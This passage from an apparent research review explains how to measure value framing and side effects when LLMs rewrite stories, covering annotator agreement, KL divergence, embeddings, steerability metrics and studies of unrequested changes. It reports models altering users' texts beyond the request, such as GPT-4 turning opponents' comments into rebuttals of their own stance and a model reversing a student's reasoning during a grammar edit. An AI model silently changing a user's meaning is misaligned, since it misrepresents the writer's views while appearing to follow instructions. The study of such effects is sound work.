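Krippendorff's alpha measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed fairly well about individualism but hardly at all about collectivism. One of them found collectivism in 205 records, while the other two found it in 29 and 73. Labels this inconsistent are a poor standard for judging a model, so the score of 0.74 for collectivism doesn't mean much. Anyone who checks story ratings against human readers could run into the same problem, since even people with relevant training and a written codebook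 may disagree about what collectivism looks like in a text.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, here one for records that show individualism and one for records that don't. A model that always answered "present" would be right on about 84 per cent of the records but would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.50. Without examples in the prompt, the seven LLMs scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on individualism, which is close to guessing. With examples, the best of them reached 0.83.

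One likely reason is that the examples showed the models how these annotators used the word "individualism" when reading court records. If so, the models may have first applied a reasonable definition that differed from the annotators'. The same mismatch could occur when a user asks for a "more individualistic" story without defining the term. But examples don't reliably help, since they lowered the same model's score for collectivism.

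The embedding models also had mixed results. The researchers calculated the chance that a record with the quality would score higher than one without it, where 0.5 is again guessing. The best model for collectivism reached 0.73 but got 0.42 for individualism, which is worse than guessing. A standard Turkish language model, not adapted to the court records, did best on individualism, at 0.71. The researchers warn that their method of combining sentence scores could reverse a ranking.

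An LLM judge could well do better on modern English stories with a detailed survey than these models did on court records. The records are short summaries by court scribes, full of fixed legal phrases, and they rarely have anything like a hero or a climax. The models also had to give a single yes-or-no answer instead of twenty ratings, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. But the results show that a model can give a confident answer about individualism and be no more accurate than chance, so a survey for stories still needs its own comparison with readers' judgments.

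### The moral of the story

Another way to measure value framing is to ask what lesson the story teaches. A reader might take "hard work brings recognition" from the "I" sentence and "people achieve more together" from the "we" sentence. Someone then has to classify each lesson as individualist or collectivist. This method accounts for the effect of the whole story, including its ending, and needs no list of features, but a one-sentence lesson can't include everything a story presents as admirable.

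Wu and Piper studied how such morals vary between people, languages and models. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages, producing 196 passages. For each passage, three people who were fluent in the language and lived in a matching region each wrote a moral, for a total of 588 human morals. Seven models were told to imagine being a native speaker from that country and wrote morals for the same passages.

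The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the morals were, and found that the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. The average cosine similarity between two morals written for the same story in different languages was about 0.42 for people, 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.68 for GPT-4o. For a Dutch detective novel, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice". People who read the same summary wrote that even experienced detectives make mistakes, that not every truth is worth revealing, and that you should trust your gut.

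The human differences between languages were tiny, so this result doesn't prove that models erase large cultural differences. Two people who shared a language were about 0.01 more similar than two who didn't, and the paper gives two different p-values for this gap, 0.054 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Most of the variety came from differences between individuals. The human morals came from hundreds of people, while one model's 14 answers are in some ways like the work of a single author, so some of the similarity among the models' answers may have little to do with culture.

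The models' morals were still good by other standards. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini were, on average, closer to a human moral than two human morals in the same language were to each other. In a separate survey of 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones. They also slightly preferred human morals from their own language and region to those from elsewhere. A single model can apparently produce a lesson that many readers accept while missing the less common ones.

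Wu and Piper had two models label each moral with psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include achievement, benevolence and tradition, but did not rate the morals as individualist or collectivist. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 36 per cent of the human morals, while Gemini assigned none to only 5 per cent. The order of the values by frequency was still similar for both models. The models seem to have had different thresholds for labelling a value as present, so percentages from different models can't be compared directly.

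A researcher could test a rewrite by asking one group of readers for the moral of the original and another group for the moral of the new version. People who don't know which version each moral came from would then classify the morals. Each version would need several readers, because a single moral, even a sensible one from a model, would not show the other readings that the text supports.

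## Measuring what the rewrite kept and what else it changed

A higher orientation score doesn't prove that a rewrite succeeded, because the model may also have made changes the user didn't ask for. Researchers therefore also measure fidelity, which is how much of the original's content the rewrite keeps, and side effects, which are unrequested changes in other properties, such as length. For example, a more individualist version of the story of Rosa's bakery loses fidelity if it leaves out the fire, and it has a side effect if it is twice as long, even if it keeps every fact.

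### Comparing word frequencies

Patil and colleagues measured fidelity with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number from information theory that expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here each distribution consists of the share of a text that each word makes up. The formula is:

D = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the share of the word w in the rewrite, and Q(w) is its share in the original. The symbol Σ means adding the results for every word that occurs in either text. A divergence of 0 means the shares are identical, and higher numbers mean they differ more. A word that is new in the rewrite has a share of zero in the original, so the formula would divide by zero. To prevent this, the researchers used additive smoothing, which normally means adding a small constant, in this case 0.00001, to the count of every word.

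Suppose a model replaces the group in a ten-word sentence with one person:

- Original: "Villagers dug all night and the spring woke at dawn."
- Rewrite: "Maria dug all night and the spring woke at dawn."

Nine words have the same share in both sentences, so they add nothing, because ln(1) = 0. "Maria" has a share of about 0.1 in the rewrite and, after smoothing, about 0.000001 in the original, so it adds 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15. "Villagers" has almost no share in the rewrite, so it adds almost nothing, and the total is about 1.15. This total depends heavily on the smoothing constant. If the constant were 0.01, the same change would score only 0.46.

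This measure can give a faithful paraphrase a very bad score. "Local people shovelled overnight until morning, when water began flowing" describes much the same events as the original in ten different words. Each new word adds 1.15, so the divergence is 11.5, ten times that of the version in which Maria does all the work.

Deleting a word hardly affects the divergence, even when it reverses the meaning. Removing "not" from the ten-word sentence "The neighbours would not lend Rosa an oven that spring" raises each remaining word's share from 1/10 to 1/9, so the divergence is ln(10/9), or about 0.11. Word order has no effect. "Rosa saved the village" and "The village saved Rosa" have a divergence of 0, although the first credits an individual and the second a group.

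KL divergence indicates how much of the original wording survives, but Patil and colleagues overstate what it measures when they call it "semantic similarity". In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how much a text's style had changed. For English sentences whose sentiment a model had reversed, it correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of the change, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They don't specify which distributions they compared, so their use may differ in detail from that of Patil and colleagues. Still, a high divergence could mean either that a rewrite lost content or that it made the change the user wanted.

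The measure also favours guided revision, which changed a median of only 32 per cent of a story's tokens (words or pieces of words). The unchanged text keeps the divergence low even if the revised passage omits the most important event, as happened with the match girl's death.

### Comparing meanings

Sentence embeddings, which researchers also use to score orientation, usually handle paraphrases better than word frequencies do. A researcher can calculate the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite and treat a high value as a sign of fidelity.

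Reversals of meaning are still a problem for embedding models. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close. This example is worse than average, since the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77 per cent of cases among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent.

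*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined an automatic check that flagged a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The check flagged none of the 56 changes that altered the meaning. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96. The score depended heavily on wording, and reversing a sentence's meaning often takes only one or two changed words, while paraphrasing it may replace nearly all of them.

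When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best embedding models did much better, giving a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Embeddings therefore do contain information about meaning, but a fixed cut-off is a poor way to use it. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type per task.

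More basically, a similarity score can't distinguish the change a user requested from a mistake. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test of 500 rewrites to show this. For each original sentence, one rewrite changed the style a lot but kept the content, while another made a smaller change and introduced an error. For example, both rewrites of a headline about the Chinese president lunching with Brazil's president sounded more positive, but one replaced Brazil's president with "the Brazilian first lady". Three people rated how well each rewrite kept the content, and the researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores.

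| Measure | Correlation with human ratings, rewrites by earlier systems | Correlation with human ratings, new test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared sequences of words) | 0.57 | -0.17 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| QuestEval (compares answers to questions about the texts) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Similarity scores did about as well as the LLM judge on rewrites by earlier systems. Pauli and colleagues suggest this is because good rewrites in those datasets happened to resemble their originals. The new test deliberately removed this coincidence, so it exaggerates how badly similarity scores would do on ordinary output. The new test is still the better guide to narrative shifts, where the user wants the values to change a lot and the facts to stay the same.

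The judge had an advantage because its prompt included the requested style, so it could ignore differences that the style explained, such as formal words in a formal version. This may help less with value framing, because the judge must decide whether a change such as giving Maria the villagers' work is part of the requested individualist version or an error. The test also used single sentences and changes such as politeness and formality, so the correlation of 0.82 may not hold for whole stories rewritten with a different value framing.

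### Checking a list of facts

A checklist avoids that decision because the user has already chosen which facts must not change. The fidelity score is the share of listed facts that the rewrite keeps.

*AFCS* (2026), a study of training text derived from Wikipedia, gives strict rules for an LLM judge that checks a new text against such a list. A fact counts as covered only if a reader could recover the exact claim from the new text. Names, dates and quantities must match exactly, and the text must connect them to the right person or thing. A story that only mentions "neighbours" and "an oven" would not cover the fact that the neighbours lent Rosa the oven.

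A checklist should pass the ten-word paraphrase about the spring and fail both the version in which only Maria digs and the sentence that lost its "not". The user also needs to see which facts are missing, because a total gives the month of the fire the same weight as the fire itself.

Short facts can also leave out the conditions and doubts attached to them. *FACTWASH* (2026), which concerns the notes that AI systems store about conversations, lists checks for whether the new text has dropped the source's negations, conditions, hedges, attributions or dates. In the spring story, a version in which one person wakes the spring would still match an entry that said only "the spring wakes".

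The user also can't find what a model has invented, such as the Nicaraguan farmer's new quotation, from a list of events in the original. The user can find these additions by making a second list from the rewrite and checking it against the original.

Researchers can automate part of this work. In *StoryLens* (2026), a study of story rewriting, GPT-4o-mini extracts statements with a subject, verb and object from both versions, such as "neighbours – lent – oven". A program pairs the statements by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o decides the unclear cases, those scoring between 0.50 and 0.85. Reversed sentences often score above 0.85, as in the polar bear example, so some reversals might never reach GPT-4o. QuestEval did poorly in the test by Pauli and colleagues, which is another reason not to trust a measure just because it is based on facts.

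### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

A rewrite can pass a checklist and still be longer, more formal or harder to read than the user wanted. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, a paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026, developed a way to measure these side effects together with the requested change. They treat a text as a point in a space with one axis for each property. Each request involves three points:

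- s is the source text.
- g is the goal, meaning the properties the user wants.
- r is the rewrite that the model produces.

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the rewrite:

steering error = |g − r|

The researchers then split this error into two parts. Miscalibration means too much or too little of the requested change. Orthogonality measures movement at right angles to the requested direction, which the user did not ask for. To calculate them, first find a, the part of the error that lies along the line from the source to the goal:

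a = (g − r) · (g − s) / |g − s|

miscalibration = |a| / |g − s|

orthogonality = √(|g − r|² − a²) / |r − s|

Miscalibration is relative to the size of the requested change, and orthogonality is relative to the distance that the text actually moved.

Suppose we plot stories with orientation on the horizontal axis, from 0 (fully collectivist) to 1 (fully individualist), and length on the vertical axis, also from 0 to 1. The source story is at (0.2, 0.5). The user wants a much more individualist story of the same length, so the goal is (0.8, 0.5), but the model's rewrite is at (0.6, 0.8).

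The rewrite misses the goal by 0.2 in orientation and 0.3 in length, so the steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. The user requested a move of 0.6 in orientation and the rewrite fell 0.2 short, so miscalibration is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The text moved 0.4 in orientation and 0.3 in length, a distance of 0.5. The user did not request the change in length, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

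Other rewrites of the same story show why a user needs all three numbers:

| Rewrite | Position | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More individualist, but longer | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Too individualist, same length | (0.95, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hardly more individualist, slightly longer | (0.25, 0.6) | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Exact copy of the source | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |

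The third rewrite has the highest orthogonality although its length changed by only 0.1, because it hardly moved in any other way. The copy has no side effects, so it gets the best possible orthogonality, but it also ignores the request. (Strictly, the formula divides by zero here, but Chang and colleagues treat copying as a trivial way to minimise orthogonality.)

The requested and unrequested parts of the change are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so they are equal when orthogonality is about 0.71, not 0.5. Orthogonality is therefore not a percentage of the total change.

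### The steerability experiment

Chang and colleagues used this framework to test how well models could rewrite texts as instructed. They measured reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length, but not values. They calculated all four scores with fixed rules. The reading score, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. An LLM judge's mistakes therefore couldn't affect the results, as they could affect an orientation score from a survey.

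The 64 source texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes. Each text had 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal was to change three of the four properties and keep the fourth the same. The prompts described the changes in ordinary words, such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and included an instruction to change nothing else.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the largest models tested, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked a random level for each property. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at making the right amount of change. Within the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8B model to 0.455 for the 70B model. Some miscalibration was unavoidable because "slightly" doesn't specify an exact amount.

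Side effects hardly decreased with model size. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest median orthogonality (0.718), typically made about as much unrequested change as requested change.

When the prompt asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made the text more formal too. Its median error was also lower when a request raised or lowered difficulty and formality together (0.404) than when it moved them in opposite directions (0.535). Similarly, if a model associates individualism with short sentences or a triumphant tone, a user who wants a quiet individualist story may have more trouble getting one. This experiment can't show whether models make such associations.

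The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Better prompts.** More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt they tried.
- **Picking the best of many attempts.** With four attempts per request, the small Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's single attempt. Improvement was slow after that, since each doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, reduced the error by 0.031 at most.
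- **Further training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B with steering error as a penalty, using only reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but average orthogonality went from 0.147 to 0.160. The earlier figure was artificially low because the untrained model had copied the source in 13 per cent of cases.

Picking the best attempt shows that the models could produce better rewrites but rarely did so on the first try. For value framing, picking the best attempt would take more computation and be riskier. A program can count the words in 128 rewrites with almost no computation, but an LLM judge would have to answer 40 survey questions about each one. If the survey is flawed, choosing the highest score will also favour rewrites whose scores the flaw inflates.

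This can happen even with simple rules. In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal without changing its reading difficulty. It replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted" and added many adverbs and interjections, which the formality formula counts as informal. The extra words also made the sentences longer, so the measured reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, though few readers would find the slang harder.

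### What later studies add

The models in this experiment are now old. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and the non-OpenAI models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Current models may well have lower errors, so the figures are better evidence that side effects need measuring than of their current size.

Later studies address related questions, but none repeats the experiment. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that control gets worse as requests become more specific, but it covers only one requested property at a time. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models that rewrote personal stories used fewer first-person words and spelled out contractions such as "can't". Having fewer first-person words could change a pronoun-based orientation score even if the story's values stayed the same.

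Side effects also occur with activation steering, which changes a model's internal numerical states while it writes instead of changing its prompt. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, examined 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour commonly changed others. The effects were often asymmetric, but the researchers could largely predict them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tested making the internal directions for different traits perpendicular before using them, which reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy, for instance, were hard to separate, perhaps because some of the example texts showed both.

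### Using the framework for values

To apply the framework to a narrative shift, a researcher would add orientation as an axis and keep properties such as length and formality as checks for side effects. The result would be only as reliable as the orientation score. The researcher would also need a separate measure of fidelity, because a story about completely different events could match the target orientation score exactly. Chang and colleagues had an LLM judge flag unrelated rewrites for a person to review, and very few had to be removed.

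The user must also decide whether making a story "more individualistic" should make it less collectivist, since the instruction doesn't specify this. The survey by Patil and colleagues scores each story separately for individualism and collectivism, so these would be two axes. If a rewrite gives Rosa more credit by removing her neighbours' help, the removal is a side effect for a user who wants to keep the story's collectivism and part of the requested shift for one who wants less of it, though it fails the checklist either way.

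## How models change values when asked only to improve a text

A model can change a text's values even when the user has not mentioned them. Suppose Rosa writes her own account of the bakery fire and asks a chatbot to tidy up the prose. In the new version, she may thank the neighbours more warmly, or barely mention them. If models regularly make such changes, a researcher who asks for a "more individualistic" story can't assume that the instruction caused all of the change in its orientation score.

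Three studies measured the unrequested changes models make to online comments, student essays and personal stories. None scored the texts for individualism or collectivism, so applying their results to value shifts in narratives takes some inference.

### Comments on same-sex marriage and Islam

*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2025) reports a study of 347 people in India and the United States. Of these, 116 read a Reddit thread of mostly negative comments about same-sex marriage or Islam and wrote a constructive comment in reply, which GPT-4 then rewrote. Another 51 people wrote two comments each and had GPT-4 rewrite them, using instructions they picked from a list or wrote themselves. The remaining 180 people helped evaluate the resulting 218 pairs of original and rewritten comments.

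The standard prompt defined constructive comments as "respectful, fact-based, balanced, and thoughtful contributions" that promote understanding rather than conflict. It included the writer's country and stance on the topic but no instruction to preserve that stance.

GPT-4 labeled passages with Schwartz's ten basic values, and two of the researchers then corrected its labels. Universalism is concern for equality and social justice, benevolence is concern for other people's welfare, security is concern for order and stability, and self-direction is freedom of thought and action. The percentages below are each value's share of all labels in a group of comments. The effect size, φ, measures how much the whole set of values changed, and researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

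| Writers | Main changes, from human to GPT-4 version | φ |
|---|---|---|
| All | Universalism 33.3% to 44.6%, benevolence 9.6% to 18.8%, security 15.6% to 9.6%, conformity 6.0% to 2.3% | 0.23 |
| Indian | Universalism 33.0% to 46.6%, conformity 5.9% to 1.6% | 0.24 |
| American | Benevolence 8.5% to 19.5%, self-direction 26.9% to 17.1% | 0.22 |
| Opponents of same-sex marriage | Universalism 19.5% to 47.3%, tradition 27.4% to 8.0% | 0.41 |
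| Opponents of Islam | Universalism 26.5% to 44.4% | 0.25 |
| Supporters on either topic | No significant change | – |

The largest change was in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage, who had appealed to tradition far more often than supporters did. Supporters had already appealed to equality and other people's welfare, so GPT-4 had less to change. Tradition's share of the value labels fell from 27.4 to 8 per cent, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have caused this only by adding other values. The rewrites would have needed more than three times as many labels as the originals, but comments averaged about five labels across both versions.

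These changes don't add up to a shift towards individualism or collectivism. GPT-4 weakened conformity and tradition, which are close to the collectivist idea of duty, but strengthened benevolence, which is close to the collectivist idea of looking after others. In the American comments it also weakened self-direction, which is closer to individualism. Because such changes can cancel out, a single orientation score might miss large changes in a comment's values.

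Some rewrites also changed the writer's position. The researchers report that, among opponents' comments, the change in values led to a more neutral or supportive stance in 89 per cent of cases. One Indian participant had argued that marriage is meant for having children and that same-sex marriage would harm the country's heritage. In GPT-4's version, marriage is "not exclusively meant for procreation" and legalization "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage". This rebuts the participant's argument, although the prompt had stated which side the participant was on. However, the 89 per cent figure is based on a small sample. In the first phase, only about ten comments came from opponents of same-sex marriage and about eighteen from opponents of Islam.

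In the final phase, people read pairs of comments without knowing how either version was produced, and chose the one closer to their own values. The original writer always came from the reader's country and shared the reader's stance.

| Readers | Supporters who chose GPT-4's version | Opponents who chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| American, same-sex marriage | 68.4% | 43.1% |
| American, Islam | 75% | 47% |
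| Indian, same-sex marriage | 67.5% | 47.5% |
| Indian, Islam | 68.3% | No significant preference |

Overall, participants in each country chose GPT-4's version about 60 per cent of the time. Supporters strongly preferred the rewrites, while opponents had only a weak preference for the human comments. Supporters can't have been responding mainly to new values, because GPT-4 had hardly changed the values in their side's comments. Several said they liked the better wording and the respectful tone. Opponents got the better wording too, but often with an argument they disagreed with, which would explain why they were more evenly divided.

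### Essays on self-driving cars and money

Asking for a "constructive" comment already hints at certain values. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used plainer requests in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. This comparison can separate the changes a model makes from those any reviser might make.

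Each model received five kinds of instruction: to revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" edit, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5 per cent. In a general revision, the models used 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns and 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

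Abdulhai and colleagues interpret this common direction as a move towards supporting self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many essays' conclusions changed. In one example, a student wrote that the country wasn't ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Claude reversed this reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that the country wasn't ready.

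The claim that even light editing changes meaning needs some qualification. The instruction for the "minimal" edit was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the changes. The grammar instruction was narrow, and it had little effect without the expert comments. On one measure of embedding distance, GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.051 when it corrected grammar and by 0.240 when it made "minimal" edits. Adding the expert comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the movement for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini, as measured with a different embedding model. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that changed the content may have been following them.

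The same paper describes an experiment in which 100 Americans wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all and 27 had it write much of the essay. The heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9 per cent more often than the essays of people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if, for example, 30 in 100 essays written alone were neutral, about 51 in 100 essays by heavy users would be.

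This result is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because participants decided how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, and might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The experiment is also mostly about models writing new text, while a narrative shift starts from a finished story.

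### Changes in different directions

Other studies suggest that models don't always pull texts towards the same mild, neutral position, which makes the change harder for researchers to correct for. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that readers judged writers' political views to be more extreme from their AI-assisted text than from their unaided text. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had one model write an argument from a given stance and a second model identify the stance. Most of the errors were shifts towards an extreme, shifts away from neutrality, or reversals.

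In a small comparison with human readers, Liu and colleagues found signs that both the writing model and the reading model contributed to the errors. They did not study rewriting, but studies of rewriting that use a model as the reader can have the same problem. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to decide which essays were neutral, so some of the difference they found could come from how GPT-4o reads text written by a model.

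Whether models make the same set of essays more positive seems to depend on how researchers measure emotional tone. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) also asked models to improve the student essays on self-driving cars, along with other argumentative texts. After revision, sentiment scores became more negative for all the English texts and strongly more positive for a set of short German ones. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words and found that revision added both positive and negative ones, with a larger increase in the positive. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that models make texts more cheerful.

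### Personal stories

The third study used stories, which makes it the closest to narrative shifts. In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen took 300 first-person accounts of real experiences, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each one under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt was to improve the story while preserving its meaning, the second was to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third was only to "rewrite the following story".

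He compared the originals and rewrites on 13 linguistic markers. When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each marker in the same direction on average. The stories became more formal, with longer words, a more varied vocabulary and 67 per cent more commas. Contractions such as "can't" fell by 31 per cent, and first-person pronouns by 8.6 per cent.

Removing the word "improve" made almost no difference. The average effect across the markers was 1.16 standard deviations with the plain rewriting prompt and 1.11 with the improvement prompt, and every marker still moved in the same direction. Asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average to 0.76, but the effect on first-person pronouns shrank by only about 10 to 15 per cent.

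Other markers concerned how the narrator tells the story. Abstract nouns and phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" became more common, while words like "because" became rarer. The narrators came across more as people who had already made sense of events than as people in the middle of them.

The study doesn't show whether the stories' values changed. Van Nuenen argues that the models mainly altered style, since the average cosine similarity between originals and rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90. But a rewrite can score this high and still change the meaning in important ways, as the reversed trial instruction showed. He notes that he didn't test whether readers would notice the changes. The stories were short and in English, and newer models have since replaced the three he used.

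### Fewer pronouns with the same values

If an orientation score is based on pronouns, a more formal style would look like a change of values. For example, a model might change "I found a flat and I signed the lease" to "After finding a flat, I signed the lease". The same person does the same things, but the share of first-person singular words falls from 22 per cent to 12.5 per cent. A researcher who counted "I" would conclude that the sentence had become less individualist, when only its level of formality had changed.

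The average fall was smaller in van Nuenen's stories, but it could still matter when researchers compare hundreds of rewrites. Because ordinary rewriting lowers the "I" count, it would exaggerate the measured effect of a collectivist rewrite and offset some of the effect of an individualist one.

Pronoun use fell much more in the student essays, by 40 to 60 per cent. A single revision can apparently change pronoun use about as much as decades of cultural change, since researchers found a 42 per cent rise in singular pronouns in American books over nearly five decades. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the essay figure includes all pronouns, even "they" and "it".

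Comparing "I" with "we" may be safer than counting "I" alone, because the ratio doesn't change when a rewrite cuts both by the same percentage. For example, a story with 20 singular and 5 plural first-person words would keep its ratio of four to one. Van Nuenen's marker combined singular and plural pronouns, so we can't tell from his results whether both fell equally.

One of his examples suggests that they might not. A health insurance executive says, "what we primarily do here is we sell health insurance products", and adds that "we have to make projections" about costs. Gemini was told only to rewrite the story, but in its version the executive has "my primary focus" and "my actuarial role", and advising others becomes something "I always" do. Van Nuenen presents the passage as an example of inflated vocabulary, but it also makes a small, unrequested shift toward individualism by turning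 the company's shared work into one person's job. Counting pronouns therefore can't distinguish changes that affect only register from changes in who gets the credit.

A diagnostic survey is less sensitive to pronouns but could have the opposite bias. Adding hindsight and phrases such as "I now realize" may make a story look more like a journey of self-discovery, which the survey by Patil and colleagues treats as individualist. An ordinary rewrite could therefore lower a story's pronoun score and raise its survey score.

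### Do users want these changes?

Users may want some of these changes. Someone who asks for a constructive comment presumably wants it to sound less hostile, and Shahid and colleagues' prompt explicitly asked for balance. A comment that describes a minority as a threat to society can hardly become respectful and balanced without losing some of its concern with security. Asking for better prose also normally makes the wording more formal.

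Users seem to like the results. In the experiment on money and happiness, heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* found that telling writers about the distortions didn't change their preference for AI-assisted text. The researchers then generated several versions of each paragraph and chose the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. Writers preferred these versions to their own text 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent without this selection. Some of what they liked may therefore have come with the distortion, though the selection could also have favoured duller paragraphs.

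Meaning may also change less often when editing is careful and limited. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a test in which models were given ordinary requests to polish academic text, such as fixing the grammar, and were told to preserve the meaning. Human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. The test used claims that people can check against evidence, and such claims may be easier to preserve than the values in a story.

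But people can like a rewrite without having asked for the values in it. A writer who opposes same-sex marriage may want a politer comment and still object to one that argues for the other side. The studies can show that a change happened and whether people liked the result. Except in clear cases like a reversed argument, they can't show whether the user wanted that change when asking for a "constructive" or "better" text. To find out, researchers would need to show writers each change and ask whether they accept it. Shahid and colleagues came close with the 51 people who could repeat the rewriting until they were satisfied, but they report the value changes for all 218 pairs together.

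### Why a test of steering needs a neutral rewrite

Researchers can measure the effect of a value instruction by having the same model rewrite the same story with and without the instruction, then comparing the two rewrites. They don't have to settle what users want to do this.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *RATE* using reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affected its score, which it should not. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the errors. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so comparing the original with the rewrite would have attributed two points to the new opening. When GPT-4o changed the opening back, the errors stayed corrected and the score remained −5.6.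 Comparing the two rewrites correctly showed that the opening had no effect.

Their method compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. For a narrative shift this would mean making a story individualist and then collectivist again, which could lose more of the plot each time. A neutral rewrite of the original is simpler and follows the same principle, since both versions have been through the model. It splits the total change into two parts:

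effect of rewriting = neutral rewrite's score − original's score

effect of the value instruction = value rewrite's score − neutral rewrite's score

Suppose a story scores 2.0 for individualism, its neutral rewrite 2.5, its individualist rewrite 3.5 and its collectivist rewrite 1.5. Each value instruction moved the score by 1.0 from the neutral rewrite. Measured from the original, the individualist instruction would seem to have three times the effect of the collectivist one (1.5 against 0.5), because neutral rewriting alone raised the score by 0.5. Using the neutral rewrite as the baseline assumes that rewriting has the same side effects with and without a value instruction, which will be only roughly true.

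Patil and colleagues measured improvement over the original stories, and their main results don't include a rewrite without a value instruction. The direct request names the value, so it is not a neutral control. They found that models were better at making stories collectivist than individualist. This could be a real difference in ability, but if the models strengthen benevolence in stories as GPT-4 did in comments, they might have moved some of the stories toward collectivism even without being asked to. A neutral rewrite would help separate the two explanations.

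Van Nuenen's plain prompt, "Please rewrite the following story", is a good starting point for a control. Words such as "improve" and "constructive" are best left out, because they leave the model to choose which values a better text would express. If the value prompt lists facts that must not change, the neutral prompt should list them too. Several neutral rewrites of each story would also show how much the score varies by chance.

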